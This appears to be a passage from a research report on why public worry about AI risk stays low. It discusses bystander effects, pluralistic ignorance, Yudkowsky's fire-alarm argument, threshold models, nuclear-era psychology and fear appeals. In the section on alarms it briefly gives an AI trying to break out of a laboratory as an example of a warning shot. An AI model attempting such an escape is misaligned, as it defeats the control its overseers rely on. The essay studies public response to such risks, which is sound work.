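These mechanisms would affect what people think, say and do about AI in different ways. If the office worker has taken her colleagues' calm as evidence, she now thinks AI is less dangerous than she did before. If she is embarrassed by her worry, she will admit it to a pollster but not at dinner. If she feels that the matter is somebody else's responsibility, she may talk about it freely but leave it to governments and experts. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, so social influence cannot have removed their concern, although it may have weakened it.

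Laboratory findings may also exaggerate how passive people are. Skeptoid, a podcast on popular beliefs, describes a study of security-camera footage from real street conflicts in several countries. At least one bystander stepped in about 90 per cent of the time, and more often when more people were present. This is compatible with each person holding back in a crowd. If ten bystanders each have only a 20 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. A street fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than an ambiguous danger, such as smoke that might be steam or the danger from AI.

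### Pluralistic ignorance

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think others do not. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) recounts a well-known case from 1993, in which Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students overestimated how comfortable other students were with heavy drinking. Many disliked it but went along with what they took to be the general opinion.

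Embarrassment and social influence produce this state together. People hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then mistake everyone else's hidden worry for calm. Diffusion of responsibility does not produce it, because people in a crowd can know that everyone is horrified and still wait for somebody else to phone for help. The state may not last. If the students in the smoke experiment really persuaded themselves that the smoke was steam, they had become calm, and each was right to think that the others were calm too.

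When people act on a mistaken belief about what others think, correcting the mistake can quickly change what they do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told young married men in Saudi Arabia how many of their peers privately supported women working outside the home, which was more than most had guessed. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not. The economist Timur Kuran used the same idea to explain why governments that seem secure can collapse within weeks once people discover how many others privately oppose them.

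Testing for pluralistic ignorance about AI would require asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The nearest evidence, four studies from June 2026 with about 1,070 participants, suggests that people don't underestimate each other's worry. Participants consistently underestimated how positively others felt about AI, which made them less willing to use it. But those studies were about adopting AI as a tool, and people who underestimate their colleagues' liking for chatbots could also underestimate their fear of superintelligence.

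Climate researchers have often compared public concern with people's estimates of it. ZME Science's *Americans largely underestimate the level of climate change policy support* (2022) reports that 80 to 90 per cent of Americans underestimated how many other Americans were concerned about climate change or supported major policies against it. Actual policy support ranged from 66 to 80 per cent, while the average guesses were around 40 per cent.

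Correcting people's beliefs about climate opinion has done less than the Saudi result might suggest. Geiger, Köhler and Delabrida (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found that people made the same kind of underestimate in all 11 countries surveyed, but telling them the true figure hardly changed what they were willing to do. Perhaps Saudi husbands who wanted their wives to work were held back mainly by what the neighbours would think, whereas people who worry about the climate also have costs and habits to consider. Worry about AI is probably more like worry about the climate in this respect.

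### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

People who sit through smoke may still get up when a fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence of a fire. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish because it creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on. He concludes that people who hesitate believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really unsure how others will see them.

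Yudkowsky argued that no event would do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) before somebody had built it. One reason is that even inventors often can't tell how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their present work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. When a machine achieves something impressive, people can say, often rightly, that the task was easier than they had thought, so every sign would remain open to dispute.

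Yudkowsky also doubted that people who confidently forecast slow progress had thought much about it. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. In a survey of researchers, one group's combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* within 121 years, while another group's gave them the same chance of being able to do every *task* within 44 years. Yudkowsky blamed the gap partly on social pressure to sound sober. Readers replied that the first group had just been asked about several jobs, including one they expected machines to take over especially late, which may have pushed their final answer later.

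Yudkowsky offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. He asks them to imagine that their estimate of when AGI will arrive is unchanged, but that everyone on Earth shares it and agrees on what to do. If acting would then feel easy, he says, the estimate wasn't why they hesitated. The test is clever, but it doesn't isolate embarrassment. The office worker's letter to her representative would be far more likely to achieve something if everyone agreed with it, so she could have a practical reason to write it only then.

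### Grace's reply

Grace accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, and she doesn't predict an alarm for AI. But she argues that even fire alarms rarely work in the way Yudkowsky describes. When the psychologist Dominic Abrams reran the smoke experiment for a video, an alarm was sounding too. A participant who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a vest did so. Grace also found many posts by people who were ignoring alarms, including in an airport and a hospital. Much of this is anecdote, and Abrams never wrote up his rerun, but it does show that an alarm doesn't reliably free people from the influence of a group.

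Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is often for simpler reasons, such as waking people who are asleep or making an unbearable noise. In a university or an office, they also mean that somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. And they give a nervous person something to point to other than her own judgement. People worried about AI already have this last kind of help, to varying degrees. Someone shy of saying that AI frightens her can cite a large survey, which Grace helped to run, in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

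Grace also questions whether shame about *fear* is what holds people back. She lists things that she would find just as hard to do in company but that wouldn't make her look frightened, such as wearing a cape, being the first to dance, or leaving a questionnaire because banknotes seem to be falling past the window. One alternative is that anybody who breaks away from a group is implicitly asking it to follow, and it is humiliating if nobody does. One test would be to have someone announce that she is going outside because she is "an unreasonably cautious person". Saying this should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they dread trying to lead and not being followed. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

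She is also not sure that the groups were mistaken. There was no fire in the experiment, and people on their own may be too jumpy. The seizure study also suggests that both kinds of embarrassment don't fully explain the hesitation, because people hesitated even when the other witnesses could not see them.

In ordinary life, Grace writes, people in a smoky room raise the alarm gradually. Somebody casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs, and a third gets up to look. Each step tests whether the others will take the matter a little more seriously. People's reactions can also make each other less concerned. Grace was once with colleagues in a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she quietly searched for news on her phone. Oliver's gym trainers seem to have done much the same when they settled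 the subject of the end of the world in thirty seconds.

She thinks societies come to worry about large dangers through the same process. A few people speak early and accept the embarrassment, evidence accumulates, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms began with a few scientists, whom others opposed, and grew until researchers met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Later, a worry may become associated with a political side, whose members then risk more embarrassment by *not* expressing it.

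Yudkowsky expects nervous uncertainty to stay much the same until it is almost too late, while Grace expects concern to ratchet up, but more slowly than it should. Her examples are mostly dangers that people did eventually take seriously, so they can't show how often concern dies out while people are still joking about a danger. She also admits that the process might be too slow for AI.

### How one person can change a crowd

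Tiny differences among everyone else may determine whether a few early speakers start a movement. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the model could equally apply to 100 employees deciding whether to say openly that AI frightens them.

Suppose each of 100 employees has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must voice concern before they will. One has a threshold of 0, another of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first speaks unprompted, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1. Those two are enough for the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken. Now suppose the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first employee speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people,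 so nobody else does. A visitor would think the first office was full of frightened people and the second contained one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 employees have the same thresholds in both.

The general rule is

share acting at the next step = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share acting now

and the process stops when the two shares are equal. The table shows how little the result can depend on people's average willingness to act. The third example comes from Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, and the rest from Granovetter.

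| Thresholds of 100 people | Average | People who act |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone has a threshold of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation just under 12.2 | 25 | about 6 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation just over 12.2 | 25 | nearly 100 |

In the third group, everybody is eager to act but nobody will go first. The same private concern can therefore produce silence in one group and an outcry in another, and observers who infer people's feelings from their behaviour will misjudge at least one group. Chance also affects the outcome. If groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent will stop after one person.

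People don't follow their thresholds this strictly. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, each person usually followed her threshold but occasionally acted too early or too late. A small amount of this randomness restarted many stalled cascades, because somebody eventually acted early. A long public calm about AI could end the same way, without any new evidence about the danger.

Friends may also count for more than strangers. In one of Granovetter's examples, a man will join once half the crowd has. So far 48 of 100 people have joined, including 15 of his 20 friends. If he counts each friend twice, the share who have joined rises to 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. By this reasoning, two worried colleagues at the next desk might affect the office worker more than another famous scientist.

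Researchers can seldom measure thresholds until people have acted, so the model is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards. It also takes the thresholds as given. If most people stay silent about AI because low worry gives them high thresholds, a first speaker will not set off a cascade.

### Whether an alarm has sounded

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes an alarm from a warning shot. A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. An alarm would be a milestone that people widely agreed to treat as a sign that AGI was near. Writers had proposed chess, Go, convincing conversation and the creation of art as milestones, but machines reached them without people having agreed to treat them as such a sign. By these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot, and even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not an alarm.

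ChatGPT came closer in one respect, because almost everybody heard of it and knew that others had too. Concern in Pew's surveys rose sharply over the following months. But a much stronger model, an open letter calling for a pause in development, and the extinction statement also came out in those months, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to ChatGPT. People also disagreed about whether ChatGPT was the beginning of AGI or a clever autocomplete.

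The extinction statement was the most deliberate attempt to create an alarm. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the organisers said they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the danger seriously. Grace had written two years earlier that an announcement by Stephen Hawking would be more like a fire alarm than a computer's victory at Go would be, because a well-known person takes responsibility for the judgement. After the statement, anyone who felt awkward about mentioning extinction could cite the heads of three leading AI companies, who had signed it. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging the potential for "catastrophic" harm.

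But people who hear a fire alarm also know what to do, whereas the statement proposed no particular action. Several signatories went back to building more powerful systems, and a member of the public who took their behaviour as evidence of how serious the risk was could reasonably have felt reassured.

The warnings of September 2026 look more like Granovetter's model, since Hubinger spoke up in support only after Coxon had spoken. Coxon also left, which the signatories had not done. Even so, later polls were mixed, and AI did not become a leading issue for voters.

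Yudkowsky has so far been right that no sign would settle the argument. After a year of extraordinary results, well-informed people still disagree by a decade or more about when AI will outdo human experts. His claim that people would stay too embarrassed to talk about the danger has held up less well. Executives, researchers and most of the American public now say that AI could be dangerous, and they came to say so gradually, much as Grace expected. But Yudkowsky also said that alarm might become respectable "very soon before the end", so he could reply that 2026 is already close to the end. Only the arrival of AGI, or a long wait for it, would show whether he is right about that.

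Embarrassment doesn't explain well why people give AI low priority. Respondents to Puck's survey had no colleagues watching them, yet hardly any chose AI. Other people's calm could still influence them, because someone who has never seen anybody panic may sincerely conclude that the rent is more urgent. A pollster could test this by asking people to guess how many Americans are very concerned that AI threatens human survival, telling a random half the true figure, and then asking everyone to rank the issues. If the informed half ranked AI higher, other people's apparent calm would be part of the reason it usually ranks so low.

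## Avoidance, helplessness and limited attention

A person who worries about AI may set the worry aside even when she has nobody to be embarrassed in front of. She may think she can do nothing about the danger, avoid whatever reminds her of it, expect the harm to fall on other people, or have too much else to worry about. Most Americans responded to the threat of nuclear war in much the same way during the Cold War, and researchers recorded that response in more detail than they have so far recorded the response to AI.

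### Living with the threat of nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske drew on more than 50 studies, most of them surveys, to describe how ordinary Americans responded to nuclear weapons. People expected a nuclear war to be horrific. By the early 1980s about 70 per cent rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. They thought a war fairly unlikely in the next ten years, but the average estimate of the chance of one in their lifetimes was one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. Fiske calculated that people were in effect giving themselves about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

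Fiske's 1987 review, *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, examines the mismatch between people's horrific beliefs about nuclear war and their muted response. People reported fear when researchers asked about nuclear war, but seldom thought about it otherwise. Most would have been very upset if a doctor had given them odds as bad as those of nuclear war. "Most people do nothing," Fiske wrote. Although 77 per cent wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their arsenals, hardly anyone wrote a letter, gave money or signed a petition.

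Americans in 2026 also voice concern about AI and support strict rules for it, but few seem to do much more. The nuclear case suggests that some explanations for this limited response are not essential, because people stayed calm about nuclear weapons without finding them friendly or useful in their daily lives. They had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, so they did not lack pictures of the danger. But when they described a nuclear war themselves, they used about twice as many abstract phrases as concrete ones, and said more about ruined buildings than about injured people.

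In November 1983 a television film, *The Day After*, tried to make the danger concrete by showing the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Fiske found that people thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, even if they had not watched the film, probably because the media discussed it so much. This effect faded after several weeks. The film did not measurably change people's views on arms control or lead large numbers of them to write to Congress. Some people rang anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. The warnings about AI in September 2026 may have had a similar effect, since they received heavy news coverage but did not make AI a leading issue for voters.

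Anti-nuclear activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than other people. They differed more in how often they thought about nuclear war and in their belief that citizens could help prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought nobody could prevent a war but expected to be able to live through one, and they reported little worry. What people thought they could do seems to have mattered at least as much as how terrible they expected the war to be. The surveys can't show whether the activists' hope led them to campaign, because campaigning may have made them more hopeful. Even the activists thought about nuclear war for only several minutes a day, so a person can apparently act on a danger without being afraid of it most of the time.

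### When people think they can do nothing

The communication researcher Kim Witte built the extended parallel process model around this belief. She proposed it in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, explains that people who hear a warning make two judgements. They first judge the *threat*, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and do nothing.

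If the threat seems serious, people judge their *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. A sunbather who is afraid of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will put some on, which Witte calls *danger control*. A sunbather who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help will turn to *fear control* instead, trying to reduce his fear by, for instance, refusing to think about cancer or deciding that the warning is manipulative.

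| | "I can do something about it" | "I can do nothing about it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious threat** | Acts to reduce the danger | Denies it, avoids the subject or resents the warning |
| **Slight or irrelevant threat** | No response | No response |

The size of the threat determines how strongly people respond, and their efficacy determines the kind of response. Fear control takes over at a *critical point*, where the threat begins to outweigh the efficacy. Someone who feels fairly capable may therefore respond well to a moderate warning but give up after a more severe one. If this is right, raising the office worker's estimate of the danger from 1 to 10 per cent could make her less likely to act. But there is no common scale for comparing threat and efficacy, so researchers can't easily predict where the critical point lies.

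The office worker could write to her representative but doubts that the letter would change anything, so she lacks only the first part of efficacy. PauseAI compares feeling powerless about AI to receiving a cancer diagnosis, then tells readers to write letters, protest, donate or join a group, which it says is "not that hard". This roughly follows Witte's advice, but a reader in the office worker's position needs evidence that letters work rather than encouragement to write one.

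Witte's two categories are also hard to apply to political dangers. She lists angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear. But if only governments and companies can reduce the danger, protesting may be the residents' most practical option. Researchers testing the model on AI would have to decide in advance whether a protest counts as danger control. Otherwise, they could use the model to explain either a quiet public or a furious one.

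Researchers have tested the theory mostly with *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The overall effect size was 0.29, so the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

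| Kind of message | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Tells people that the action works or that they can do it | 0.43 |
| Does not tell them | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once, such as getting a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Very frightening instead of moderately frightening | −0.05 (no clear difference) |

As the model predicts, frightening messages worked better when they included reassurance about efficacy. Messages without that reassurance still helped on average, although the strong form of the theory predicts that they will backfire. Tannenbaum and her co-authors found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Very frightening messages did about as well as moderate ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

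Defenders of the model can reply that leaving out the reassurance does not make people feel helpless. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet already knows that he could quit, and Witte herself expects people to fall back on what they already believe when a message doesn't mention efficacy. A fairer test would vary both threat and efficacy and measure what people did. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six studies that did this. In those, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a warning may achieve nothing with people who really do feel helpless.

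Both reviews support telling people what they can do, but their conclusions differ on whether fear works without such advice. This matters greatly for AI because nobody can recommend a protective step comparable to wearing sunscreen. Most of the messages Tannenbaum and colleagues studied were about personal hazards such as smoking, and a person who stops smoking lowers their own risk whatever others do.

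Witte also cites a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations. Only 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40 per cent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 per cent asked about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. If people feel the same way about AI, they would rather hear about prevention, protection and effects than another estimate of the chance of extinction.

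### Avoiding reminders

Participants in an experiment on fear appeals read the message because the researcher puts it in front of them. At home they could turn the page. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, set two conditions for saying that somebody actively avoids information:

1. She knows that the information is available.
2. She can get it free of charge, or would avoid it even if it were free.

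An office worker avoids information about Hubinger's estimate only if she sees an article about it, could easily read it and would rather not know. If she has never heard of the estimate, she is ignorant of it, and if she has read his reasons and found them weak, she disbelieves it. Most people who skip articles about AI probably do so because they have other things to do with their time, not because they would rather not know.

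Charging people to avoid information can help to separate the two. In one experiment that Golman and his co-authors describe, participants could take a free test for two incurable herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first virus, and 16 per cent did so for the second, which is sexually transmitted and which most participants thought more serious. Staying ignorant saved these people nothing, so they evidently preferred not to know, and more people avoided the result when the news could be worse.

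Outside the laboratory, fear is often a minor reason for avoiding information. Among people at high risk of HIV who had taken a test, 18 per cent never came back for the result. Only 23 per cent of those people, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said they were afraid of it.

People also avoid news they more or less know already. Investors check their portfolios less when the stock market has fallen, although they have usually heard about the fall. The office worker could likewise remember Hubinger's figure and still scroll past the next article about him. In another experiment, people listened to speeches through static that they could reduce by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more during a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than during one that supported it, and non-smokers did the opposite.

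Disbelief can be a way of avoiding bad news, because people often judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In one study, participants said how much they would pay for a gamble with unclear odds. They offered more after learning that the odds were better than they might have been, but did not offer less after learning that the odds were worse. Someone who dismisses every warning about AI may have good arguments or may not want the warnings to be true. Knowing whether they examine reassuring articles just as closely would help to tell which.

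Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, may be an example of avoidance. He took years to accept that his work might be dangerous. PauseAI quotes him as saying later, "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it." He was explaining his behaviour in hindsight, so he may be describing a motive he did not have at the time, but he had little to gain by admitting to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, list the wish to avoid thinking about death as an obstacle to campaigning on extinction. The evidence from fear appeals gives this idea little support. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death lead people to protect their self-esteem, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of its predictions and confirmed none. However, the fear-appeal experiments could not detect people who would have turned away before reading. A better test,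 which nobody seems to have run, would offer some people a few dollars to read a page about extinction from AI, offer others the same amount to read an equally long page about something dull, and compare how many in each group accept.

### Expecting AI to harm other people

People can also accept that a danger is real without worrying much about it if they expect it to affect someone else. The clearest figures are about jobs and come from Gallup and two Quinnipiac polls taken a year apart.

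| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac) | 56% | 70% |
| Employed people concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (Quinnipiac) | 21% | 30% |
| Workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete (Gallup) | 20% | 27% |

The figures in the first row are from a table of trends published by Quinnipiac University (2026), and TechSpot reports those in the second. The Gallup figures are from *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). TechSpot also quotes Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac, who said people seem readier to predict a tougher market than to "picture themselves on the losing end".

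Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a similar gap in an Ipsos survey. Two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. But only 10 per cent of those earning less than $50,000, and 5 per cent of high earners, thought it would replace their own job.

Workers can consistently believe that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that their own job is safe. If AI eliminates one job in ten, nine workers in ten will be right to think themselves safe. A pollster would have to ask for probabilities to find a mistake. Suppose 100 workers each think that AI will eliminate 20 of their 100 jobs, but each puts the chance of losing their own at 5 per cent. Their individual estimates imply 5 expected losses, not 20, so they can't all be right. This calculation isn't possible with the published polls, which compare predictions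 about the job market with worry about one's own job.

So far, workers who expect to keep their jobs despite AI have mostly been right. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3 per cent of workers have lost a job to AI, based on a poll of 1,250 employed adults. In the same poll, 6 per cent had found jobs that AI created and 9 per cent had received promotions linked to it. The poll could not show what will happen to other workers as AI improves.

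Many people also worry about their families. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll described by Konduparty, 53 per cent of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. This is less inconsistent with Quinnipiac's 30 per cent than it looks. If a woman has a 30 per cent chance of worrying about her own job and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of worrying about her husband's, the chance that she worries about at least one is

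1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 per cent

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer, is a clearer case of people exempting themselves from a risk without good reason. In 1988 American officials advised 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but Witte reports that the public hardly responded. People tended to believe that the level in their own home was below average. At most half of homes can be below the median, so many of them must have been wrong.

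People may be calm about AI's effect on jobs partly because they expect to keep their own, but that can't easily explain why they are calm about extinction, which would kill everyone. Most Americans in the 1980s did not expect to survive a nuclear war, yet they seldom worried about one.

### Too much else to worry about

The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about others. If so, people worried about rent, health care and a war could have little capacity left to worry about AI. Studies of the 2008 recession supported the hypothesis, finding that people became less concerned about climate change as the economy got worse. The Covid pandemic allowed a stronger test because it gave almost everybody a large new worry at once.

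For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious during the pandemic as before. The average rating on the fourth measure, its seriousness "for you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Three months into lockdown, 55 per cent said climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, while 33 per cent chose Covid.

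But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, also found that attention to climate change and terrorism fell during the pandemic while worry about them did not. The limit may therefore be on attention rather than worry.

Two other studies found some decline in the emotion itself. *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’* (2022) reports a small but statistically significant fall in climate worry among 7,998 Norwegians between January 2020 and January 2021, mainly among people born before 1980. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* analyses nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and finds less fear and anxiety in them. The British survey measured beliefs about climate change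 and recommends that future studies measure feelings too, since people may well keep their beliefs during a crisis that makes them worry less.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's worries by 2020, but was not one in 2008. Most people started worrying about AI only around 2023, so this worry could still be displaced as easily as worry about climate change was during the recession. Comparing worry about AI before and after an unrelated shock, such as a financial crisis, would show whether this is true.

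AI's low rank among political issues is not evidence that other worries have reduced concern about it. When a poll allows only one answer, AI loses a vote each time someone switches from AI to another issue, even if nobody has become less worried about AI.

The same idea appears in arguments about AI. Critics of extinction warnings often complain that the warnings distract the public from harms AI is already doing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They took real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite the headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that only the content would differ. One group saw five headlines about catastrophe, another five about present harms, and a third five about AI's benefits. A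 control group saw none. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Date (2024) | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them: +0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact: −0.42 on a 10-point scale (borderline). Likelihood: +0.36 (not significant) |
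| 13 June | 4,800 Americans | Impact: +0.11. Likelihood: +0.07 (neither significant) |

The fall in perceived impact in May is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines did have their intended effect, as people who read about catastrophe rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing one on a five-point scale.

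*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on these results, concludes that claims of distraction are generally false. The experiments support this for individuals' ratings just after reading a few headlines. But participants could rate every risk as serious, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which risks they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore says the results leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The results do suggest that the office worker's worry about her job need not stop her from worrying about extinction.

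### Whether it is reasonable to set a fear aside

Fiske begins her article with a friend who has cancer, then reveals that the friend stands for the average American and the cancer for nuclear war. The friend has about one chance in three of dying from the cancer. She believes she can't change her odds, seldom worries and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial.

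She argues that staying unworried and inactive is not irrational if people are right that their own activism would achieve nothing. Golman and his co-authors similarly count the pleasure of not knowing as a real benefit. Someone at risk of an incurable genetic disease may live happily for years because they have not taken the test. An emotion can fit a danger without being useful. An office worker who lies awake every night worrying about AI is tired the next day and has not made anybody safer.

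Fiske also warns other researchers against assuming that calm people must be suppressing a fear like the researchers' own. Some may be, as Lifton thought when he wrote of psychic numbing. But if an observer treats every calm person as being in denial, no evidence could show that someone isn't very worried.

The weak point in this defence is the belief that one can do nothing. Even if that may be true of each citizen alone, many acting together might have an effect, and the belief is also convenient. Fiske observes that nobody really knows whether citizens' protests help to prevent a nuclear war. The office worker doesn't know what a thousand letters about AI would achieve either, and she won't find out if she avoids the subject altogether.

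Her reasons for setting the fear aside may also stop applying. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026) warns that nuclear threats are increasing, perhaps to levels not seen since the worst periods of the Cold War. Somebody who sensibly stopped thinking about nuclear war in 1991 could have missed this. The office worker could forget about AI on most days and still read about it properly every few months and before she votes. She would then be setting the fear aside without ignoring the danger, provided she would act on what she read.
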